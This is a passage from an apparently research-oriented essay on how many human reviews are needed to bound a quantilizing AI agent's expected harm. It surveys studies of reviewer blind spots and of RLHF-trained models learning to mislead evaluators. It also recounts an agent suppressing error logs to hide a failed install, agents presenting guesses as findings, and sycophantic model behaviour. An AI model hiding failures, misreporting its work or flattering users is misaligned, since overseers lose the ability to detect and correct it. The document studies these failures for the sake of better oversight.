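If missed harm is independent of proxy utility, the top 1% of actions contains 1% of it, and the quantilizer causes no more of it on average than the reference policy. Missed harm then adds 0.0005 to the quantilizer's expected harm, well within the target of 0.01. If all of it lies in the top 1%, the quantilizer causes 100 times as much of it as the reference policy, or 0.05. Missed harm reaches the target on its own once a fifth of it lies in the top 1%.

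Shrinking q makes a large difference to expected cost only when the harmful actions that reviewers missed score well. If those actions are the best-scoring ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.0005 chooses only them, and its expected cost is 1. If they are scattered evenly through the ranking, its expected cost remains 0.0005. Two designers who see the same clean reviews but disagree about s could therefore disagree by a factor of 2,000 about the agent's expected cost.

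Designers can check whether reviewers flag high-scoring actions more often than others, but the result is weak evidence about the harms reviewers miss. Reviewers may be good at noticing clumsy mistakes, which usually score badly, and poor at noticing a clever plan with a hidden flaw, which usually scores well. Designers would then see flagged harm fall as proxy utility rises, even though the missed harm was concentrated among the highest-scoring actions.

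### Why missed harm may score well

Some hidden harms should be rarer among high-scoring actions. A trader who misreads a price will often lose money as well as disturb the market, so the mistake scores low on a proxy based on profit, and the quantilizer avoids it. Harms that help produce the high score are more worrying, such as a risk that raises this year's profit but whose losses don't appear in the accounts until the market falls.

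Reviews are likely to contain many of the same errors as the proxy, since the same people often supply both. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained against a reward model, which always contains some error, partly because of human biases. If such a reward model serves as the proxy utility, an action that people tend to overrate will score well for that reason, and similar people will then give it a low judged cost when they review it.

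Selection can also produce a correlation when errors are unrelated to true value. Suppose true values run from 0 to 10, and a fault adds 1,000 to the score of one action in a hundred, whatever its true value. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks only actions with inflated scores. The average overstatement is 10 under the reference policy and 1,000 under the quantilizer, so selection multiplies it by the full factor of 100.

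How much this matters depends on how the designers defined cost. If cost means the shortfall of true value below the score, the quantilizer's expected cost has risen a hundredfold. If cost means being worse than doing nothing, it has not risen, because the selected actions have the same average true value as the rest, though this also means the agent has gained nothing by selecting them.

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of this result. They write the score as true utility plus an error, and consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random from the actions scoring above a threshold. They treat two cases, both with an error independent of true utility. In the first, the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than along any exponential curve. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, then as the threshold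 rises, the average true utility of the selected actions falls back to that of the base distribution, because almost every very high score comes from a large error. In the second, the error's tail falls off faster than exponentially, and average true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true utility has no upper limit.

Both results assume that error and true utility are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice. When an action scores highly by sacrificing something the score omits, the error rises as true utility falls. Selecting for the score can then make the agent worse than doing nothing, which independent errors alone would not do.

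The people whose behavior makes up the reference policy may also have been pursuing a high score. A commenter on the forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that human teachers might all exploit the metric as far as they can, in which case nothing limits the hidden loss in their demonstrations. Traders on commission have this incentive, and they also have a reason to make their best-paid trades look respectable to a reviewer. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a related worry about drawing actions from a generative model. Seeking better performance can mean sampling what very capable agents would do, which is riskier and more likely to include the actions of deceptive agents.

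These arguments make a positive correlation plausible but don't determine the value of s. Designers who want to rely on a multiplier smaller than 1/q need evidence about the particular task, such as harms discovered years after reviewers approved the actions. Without such evidence, they have to plan for an expected cost of 0.05 from the blind spot.

### Reviewing the selected actions

Designers can check more directly by showing reviewers the actions the quantilizer would choose, before it carries any out. The share of these actions that are harmful is the quantilizer's expected cost, so the designers don't have to divide by q. To show that this cost is at most 0.01, they need 3/n = 0.01, or 300 clean reviews instead of 30,000. With a sensitivity of 0.3, they need 1,000 instead of 100,000. A computer still has to draw and score about 30,000 actions to find 300 in the top 1%, but this is usually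 much easier than having people review all 30,000.

Of 30,000 draws from γ, about 300 fall in the top 1%. According to the drug-safety guide, the rule of three applies to subgroups as well as to whole samples, so if reviewers flag none of those 300, the designers have their limit for this quantilizer. Reviewers can skip the other 29,700 draws because the quantilizer will never take those actions.

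Those extra reviews do provide a ceiling on the reference policy's cost that holds for every proxy utility, while a review of selected actions holds only for the proxy and the q that produced them. Designers who revise the proxy ten times need ten sets of 300 reviews. That is still only 3,000 reviews, but repeated testing weakens the evidence. Suppose each of the ten proxies leads to a quantilizer with a 1% rate of harm. Each has about a 5% chance of passing with no flags, and the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%. If the designers keep trying proxies until one passes, it may have passed only because its sample happened to contain no harmful actions.

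Veterinary epidemiologists choose between similar approaches. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for representative and risk-based surveys, all of which allow for tests with imperfect sensitivity. An intermediate option is to sample some groups of actions more heavily and then weight the results to recover the average for the whole policy.

Wei and colleagues tested that option on the comments that their keyword filter had let through, of which 4.1% were toxic. They wanted an estimate within 20% of the true share with 95% probability. They used a trained classifier to sort the comments into groups by predicted toxicity, labeled a few from each group to see how much the labels varied, and then labeled more from the groups with the most variation. The best version of the method needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did. If the designers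 of the quantilizer wanted the same relative precision for a harm with a prevalence of 0.0001, simple random sampling would take about 960,000 reviews. Even half of that is far more than the 30,000 reviews they need for an upper limit.

Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but cannot bias the estimate, because people make the final decision on each sampled comment. The estimate is therefore unbiased with respect to human labels. Each comment in their data had at least ten annotators and counted as toxic if half of them called it toxic. A harmful comment that most annotators misread would count as harmless, however well the researchers chose their sample. Better sampling reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the judged cost, which can still differ from the true cost.

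Reviewing selected actions does not remove the blind spot. If all the actions in the blind spot are in the top 1%, they make up 5% of the quantilizer's choices. About 15 of the 300 selected actions are then harmful, reviewers pass all 15, and the designers conclude that the expected cost is at most 0.01 when it is at least 0.05. Reviewers may also be less sensitive to other harms, because high-scoring actions may include more harms that are hard to notice. A sensitivity measured on ordinary draws from γ may therefore be too high for these actions. If sensitivity falls from 0.3 to 0.1, 1,000 clean reviews support a limit of 0.03 rather than 0.01.

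The designers can combine the direct review with the quantilizer's guarantee:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[h] + E_γ[m]/q

Designers can measure the first term with a few hundred reviews. For the second, they need an upper bound on the harm that reviewers miss in the reference policy. The quantilizer retains an advantage over other agents here. A maximizer might choose an action that the reference policy hardly ever takes. Designers could review that action in the same way and reject it if it looked harmful, but a small average missed cost under γ would place almost no limit on the harm that reviewers missed in it.

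### Rare actions with very large costs

The example has so far assumed that every harm costs 1. Suppose instead that one in a million of the reference policy's actions costs 1,000,000 and the rest are harmless. Suppose also that reviewers would immediately recognize the costly action as dangerous. This action gives the reference policy an expected cost of 1, which is 10,000 times the ceiling. If it falls in the top 1%, the quantilizer takes it once in 10,000 choices and has an expected cost of 100.

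A sample of 30,000 draws has a 97% chance of not containing the action, in which case the average judged cost is zero. In the other 3% of samples, the average is usually about 33. Hardly any sample gives a figure near the true value of 1, although the average over all possible samples is exactly right. The designers would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, or about 30,000 if they drew from the quantilizer's selected actions instead.

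When costs can be as high as C, n clean reviews by perfect reviewers bound the expected cost at 3C/n, because every harmful action missing from the sample might have the maximum cost. With C = 1,000,000, establishing the ceiling of 0.0001 would take 30 billion clean reviews of actions from γ. Reviewing the selected actions directly would take 300 million. If C has no limit, no number of clean reviews can bound the expected cost. A designer therefore needs an independent reason to think C is small, such as a cap on how much money a trading agent can move.

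A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the original policy's, even when costs are heavy-tailed. Methods that limit only the average difference from the original policy lack this protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original policy's reward is heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of that difference. The same reasoning applies to costs. A policy could take the one-in-a-million action once in a thousand choices with a divergence of only about 0.006, and its expected cost would rise from 1 to about 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have an expected cost of at most 100. However, when costs are heavy-tailed, the designers cannot reliably estimate the original policy's expected cost, which 1/q multiplies.

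Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models for language. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. Because sampling explores the extreme tail inefficiently, they also used an optimization method to search for text that the larger model would score highly. The best text it found scored about 2.2, against an average of about 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary output, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. They took the results as a sign that these rewards, and probably their errors, are light-tailed. However, a quantilizer's designers need to know about the tail of the true cost. That tail could be heavy even if the proxy's is not, because a harm that the proxy omits can be enormous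 without changing the score.

Deliberate search could still help designers find a dangerous action that reviewers would recognize. If the reference policy is a language model, the designers can also calculate the action's probability, γ(a). The action adds at most γ(a) × c(a)/q to the quantilizer's expected cost. For text as improbable as Kwa and colleagues' best example, that amount is negligible unless c(a) is astronomically large. But a vast number of differently worded texts may do the same damage, and the designers would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

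## Why reviewers miss harm they could recognize

Designers need more clean reviews for the same limit when reviewers have lower sensitivity. When psychologists and computer scientists have tested capable people on searching images, checking code and judging answers, they have often missed a third or more of what they were looking for. A sensitivity of 0.3 may therefore not be too pessimistic, even for reviewers who understand the subject and have all the evidence in front of them.

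### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Radiology research first raised the concern, and in 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in visual search (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

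Targets in real searches are often rarer than that. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause. The quantilizer's designers want no more than one harmful action in 10,000, so reviewers have to find something 30 to 40 times rarer than breast cancer is in those screenings.

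A safer reference policy is therefore harder to check. Designers have to draw more actions before a harmful one appears, and reviewers are more likely to miss it when it does. The size of that increase is uncertain at such low rates. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, defines low prevalence as anything from 1% to 30%.

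Caruso and colleagues describe a leading explanation in which people require more evidence before calling something a target when targets are rare, and may also give up searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from other items stays much the same. A reviewer can therefore see a dangerous step in a trading plan and still decide that it is probably fine. Attention also wanders, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

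The prevalence effect can also mislead designers who measure sensitivity by testing reviewers on actions whose harm is already known, if they include many harmful actions to keep the test short. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which lower prevalence alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions in a test set that is half harmful, but only 60% in the real review. Designers who assume a sensitivity of 0.9 will stop after about 33,000 clean reviews, believing that they have limited the quantilizer's expected cost to 0.01 when the correct limit is 0.015.

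Reviewing the actions that the quantilizer would select reduces this problem. If the quantilizer exactly meets its target, one in 100 of those actions is harmful, so harmful actions are somewhat less rare among the ones reviewers see.

The effect also depends on how common reviewers believe the targets are. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, it was weaker or absent unless participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. This feedback also taught them how rare the targets were. In some classification tasks the effect reversed, and people stretched a category to cover more cases as its members became rarer.

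Reviewers of a reference policy would seldom get feedback, since nobody knows the true cost. If they behaved like the participants in those classification tasks, they would flag more harmless actions as the policy became safer, which is the safer kind of error. However, reviewers can learn that harm is rare without feedback, for instance when the designers tell them the policy is trusted.

### Labeling rare cancer cells

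Telling people the prevalence seems to be enough to produce the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes two experiments from 2021 in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students practiced with feedback and then worked without it, but before each block of images the experimenters told them what share of the cells was cancerous. The shares were 25%, 50% and 75% in one experiment and 10%, 50% and 90% in the other. In both, students missed more of the cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rarer. At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

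Epping and colleagues then took seven students' answers for each image and went with the majority. This reduced misses at every prevalence except 10%, where it increased them. They explain why with a simple case. If three people each have the same independent chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer has a probability p of catching the harm, a majority of three independent reviewers is less likely to catch it than one reviewer whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.489, the figure for a cancerous cell at 10% prevalence, the majority's probability is 0.484. The loss is small with three reviewers but grows as more people vote. A majority vote makes detection worse if most reviewers miss the harm, which is most likely when harm is rare.

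For their own experiment, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants labeled cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They also labeled other images, mixed in with these, that determined the prizes, and they saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers set the share of cancerous cells among these feedback images to either 20% or 50%. They asked some participants for a yes or no and others for a probability.

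When half of the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. When only 20% were cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells regardless of how they answered. The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities statistically, using the feedback images to estimate how far people misjudged the chance of cancer. The table shows approximate miss rates for the 20% condition.

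| Source of the label | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Nine people, each person's probabilities corrected separately | 55% |
| The same, with the group's average corrected as well | 9% |

Correcting each person separately backfired. Epping and colleagues note that such corrections can be unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of images with known answers. Correcting the group's average worked much better, and false alarms stayed at about 3%. To copy this method, the quantilizer's designers would need actions whose true cost they already know and that resemble the ones reviewers get wrong. It is unclear whether a correction that works when one case in five is positive would work when one in 10,000 is.

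Using a model trained on human judgments does not avoid the problem. Epping and colleagues trained neural networks on the yes-or-no labels in the table, and the networks missed 24% of the cancerous cells, only slightly fewer than the labels did.

Most other remedies have not worked well. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to reduce the effect in visual search, including showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before answering. Having two people search has given mixed results. The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. But this question produces a false alarm on every image without a target, and the effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target. *Graded prioritisation of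 targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones, though prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

The most practical remedy is to plant known targets. Wolfe and colleagues inserted a short run of images, half of which contained a target, and told people after each one whether they had been right. This improved detection of the rare targets in the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues got a similar improvement by scattering 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Many countries require something like this at airports, where software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners.

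Designers could likewise mix known harmful plans into a review of trading plans. In a further experiment, however, Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters and planted one more often. This mainly helped people find that letter. Planted plans should therefore help reviewers catch similar plans, but probably not a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

### Checking the work of AI agents

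A reviewer can take in a blood cell at a glance, but has to investigate a trading plan or a piece of code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that an automatic check detected, and in two it contained an error that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

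In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a positive balance instead of zero. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded outcome. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Hidden errors (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
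| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly all participants checked something, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to look over its own work. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the error but did not realize what it meant. A quantilizer's reviewers have to flag harm but not repair it, so the relevant figure for them is the 30 errors that participants recognized, a sensitivity of 0.42.

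After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the hidden error and 4.12 when they had not. Success varied far more than confidence did. Participants fixed 8% of the errors in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, and beginners fixed 17% while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error in place. If designers asked for a second opinion only when the first reviewer felt unsure, most of the missed errors would therefore not get one.

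Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the hidden error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so the figures do not show that slower reviewers catch more errors. Participants who caught one hidden error but missed the other usually rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

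Errors that participants could not overlook seem to have made them more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden error came immediately after a task with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, reviewers of a safe reference policy would have trouble staying alert, since they may see thousands of harmless actions in a row.

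Some professional developers take a similar shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports this from interviews with 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work. Interviews cannot measure how often the shortcut lets an error through.

A better display of the evidence might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary log of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had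 estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of the agent's wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

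In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the ordinary log. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the log, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. They took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log.

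The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this false confidence. The interface showed a check mark whenever the agent's log listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. Reviewers of a reference policy would run the same risk if each action came with an explanation from the model that proposed it.

### Wrong answers as a stand-in for harm

Researchers study questions and programs with known right answers so they can score the reviewers. But a mistake is not the same as harm. A wrong price for an aquarium pass does almost no harm, while a trading plan can make the expected profit and still destabilize a market. A reviewer who checks whether the plan will work may never ask who would lose if it did. The refund error in the coding study is closer to a real harm, since it would overcharge customers if a company used the code.

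These studies are better evidence of how review fails than of how often reviewers would miss harm. Some features of the experiments make people look better than they would be in a real review. For example, two-thirds of the coding tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Other features make people look worse. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and a reviewer who believed that lives depended on the answer might work harder. The coding study's sensitivity of 0.42 therefore can't be used directly to calculate a cost ceiling.

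Hospitals have physicians reread the records of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. This review resembles the designers' task more closely, because the harm is serious, the reviewers are experts, and they have to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different action. But the correct answers are unknown, so a hospital can only compare the physicians' judgments with one another.

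Even that comparison can mislead when preventable deaths are rare. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 deaths and each call ten preventable, but only three deaths are on both lists. They agree on 86 of the 100 cases, but two people who each picked ten at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.22 here. A high kappa would still not establish that the physicians had found most of the preventable deaths, because both might have overlooked the same mistake in a patient's record.

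### Reference policies trained on human approval

Harm is also harder for reviewers to catch if the reference policy is a language model that developers have already trained on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train the model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's ratings. This training acts as an earlier round of review, so the harmful actions that remain may be those that people tend to accept.

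Suppose 1% of a model's actions are harmful, reviewers always recognize 90% of these, and approval training removes exactly the actions they would flag. The model is then about ten times safer, with roughly 0.1% of its actions harmful. But reviewers with the same blind spots will approve all the remaining harmful actions, so more reviews would not reveal them.

Training on approval may also make errors harder to recognize. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They used two reward models for the question answering, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot outputs. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model,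 so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a benchmark, which imitated the simple tests their evaluators tended to write.

The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they caught (their sensitivity to errors) on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

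| Task and reward | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by judgments of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, rewarded by general chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, rewarded by two easy tests | 70% | 52% |

Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators guessing at random would have caught half of the wrong answers. After training, the actual evaluators caught fewer than half. If seven evaluators each independently had a 35% chance of catching a wrong answer, a majority vote would catch only 20%.

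People with no time limit had found the right answers in the same passages, so the evaluators had the evidence they needed. They also put slightly more effort into programs from the trained model, spending 558 seconds on average compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and often passed all the evaluators' tests while failing much of the benchmark's full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

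The models were small, only ten people judged the programs, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the percentages may not apply to later models or more patient reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites more recent research that fits the same pattern. In one study, flattering models validated users more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. In another, researchers found real conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs or values became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favorably. Both studies show that people can approve of outputs that mislead them, but neither measures how training changes a reviewer's ability to catch errors.

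Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. People who supervise agents have to approve so many steps that they stop reading closely, and developers may then train the next model on these careless approvals. This is an argument in a position paper, not an experimental result, but a quantilizer's designers should consider it if their reference policy learned from such approvals.

A version of the model from before approval training could serve as the reference policy. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, this earlier version was correct about as often as the trained one, and people caught more of its errors. Harm may not follow the same pattern, because approval training probably removes many openly harmful actions that an earlier version would still take. The earlier version could therefore have a higher expected cost, but more of that cost would appear in the reviewers' ratings.

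## Harms that a sampled action does not show

In most of the experiments described so far, the evidence was available, so a more careful reviewer could have caught the errors. More care makes no difference if the record omits the decisive fact or if only a specialist would recognize the flaw. It also helps little when harm builds up over months or arises only from the combination of many individually harmless actions. Reviewers can miss the harm in each of these cases, and reviewing more actions doesn't make them less likely to miss it.

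### Facts missing from the record

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF in cases where the human evaluators see only part of what the agent does. In one example, an agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

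The evaluator therefore has to guess, assigning probability p to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The table uses Lang and colleagues' values, with the penalty for hiding an error set at 1.

| What happens after the drivers install | True value | What the log contains about CUDA | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | Nothing | 1 − 6p |
| CUDA installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
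| CUDA fails and the agent logs the error | −4 | Failure | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent discards the error | −5 | Nothing | 1 − 6p |

An evaluator with p = 0.1 values a log without CUDA at 0.4, although a hidden failure is really worth −5. An honest record of the failure gets −4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to discard error messages whenever the value of a log without CUDA, 1 − 6p, is above −4, which is true for any p below 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agents switched to honest logging at the predicted threshold. An evaluator that is too suspicious causes a different problem. With p = 0.9, it values the same log at −4.4. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, but it learns to attempt the installation because even a logged failure gets a higher value, −4.

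Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever appearances lead training to the wrong policy, provided that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value in the evaluator's eyes. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what the policy does, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

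J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value, J_obs, than the truly best policy but a lower true value, J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the policy gives up some true value to be underestimated less, which they call overjustification. Overestimation has the same form as missed cost, since both measure how much worse an action is than the reviewer thinks.

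A system that knew exactly what the evaluator believed could sometimes partly correct for this. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value they place on the two cases, and more feedback cannot separate them. In a second example, about another software package, the choices contained enough information to recover the true values. In four tests across the two examples, ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

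A quantilizer's designers may be able to estimate k even when the record is incomplete. Suppose every action from the reference policy leaves the same uninformative log, and 1% of the actions cause a hidden failure with a cost of 10. Reviewers who know that 1% figure can assign each action a cost of 0.1, and their average will be exactly right even though they can't identify any of the failures. (Lang and colleagues make a similar point about an evaluator who knows the policy precisely, a case they call unrealistic.) But these reviewers couldn't check the actions a quantilizer selected. With q = 0.01, if all the failures are in the top 1%, each selected action costs 10 and the reviewers still report 0.1. Somebody would also have had to inspect the computers themselves to discover the 1% figure.

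Sometimes the missing facts concern the person affected. Jafari and colleagues point out that the same reply about mental health may help one user and harm another, depending on characteristics that raters can't observe. Clinicians can normally also observe a patient's posture and body language.

### Flaws that only a specialist can see

Reviewers can have the full record but lack the training to interpret it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 non-experts rated answers to medical questions. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the others, which physicians labeled as high or low in accuracy. On average, participants rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

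In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from a public medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople then rated the same 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians rated the models quite differently, and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete.

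This evidence is weaker than it first appears because only the physicians rated accuracy and harm. Laypeople rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may explain part of the difference between models. They describe physicians and laypeople as generally aligned. Their results suggest that laypeople's trust is a poor guide to quality, but not that laypeople would miss harm if asked to look for it.

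In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of medication advice, evaluators at three levels of experience judged whether answers contained factually wrong information. The table shows how many answers each level flagged.

| Evaluator | Physicians' answers flagged (of 70) | Chatbot's answers flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4 | 32 |
| Advanced | 5 | 23 |
| Expert | 12 | 39 |

If all 12 of the physicians' answers that the expert flagged did contain errors, the beginner caught at most a third of them. The gap between the beginner and the expert was much smaller for the chatbot's answers, perhaps because many of the chatbot's errors were more obvious. A reference policy built from competent human work would probably resemble the physicians' answers more than the chatbot's. But the evaluators agreed poorly, and the beginner flagged more of the chatbot's answers than the advanced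 evaluator did, so some of the flags may have been false alarms.

Having beginners screen the actions and pass on only the ones they flag might save specialists' time, but then specialists can't catch the errors that beginners miss. If beginners catch a third of the errors, the whole process can catch at most a third. Specialists would need to see actions that looked fine to everyone else, and they would need expertise in the right subject. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better Python programmers fixed more hidden errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

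Specialists can also misjudge harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The designers also have to know which specialists to ask. A trading plan might break a securities law, overload an exchange's software or drain a pension fund, and a lawyer could easily miss the last two. If nobody has studied the harm, there are no specialists to ask.

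### Harm that appears later or adds up

When harm takes time to appear, reviewers have to predict it. Designers could instead carry out sampled actions on a small scale and wait, but they might not wait long enough. Suppose 30% of harms of a certain kind appear within three months. A three-month follow-up then has a sensitivity of 0.3, so the designers need about 100,000 clean results instead of 30,000. If none of the harms appear before the sixth month, the follow-up has a sensitivity of zero and no sample is large enough. Jafari and colleagues describe mental health as a field where consequences unfold over months and years, and experts can't see them when they rate a reply.

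The harm from each action can also be too small for reviewers to record. Suppose every reply from a chatbot does 0.001 of harm, and reviewers round this down to zero. All 30,000 reviews then record no harm, but the expected harm is ten times the ceiling of 0.0001. A quantilizer would raise the expected harm further only if the harm were concentrated in high-scoring replies.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before releasing it.

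| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It went ahead because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version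 on Monday.

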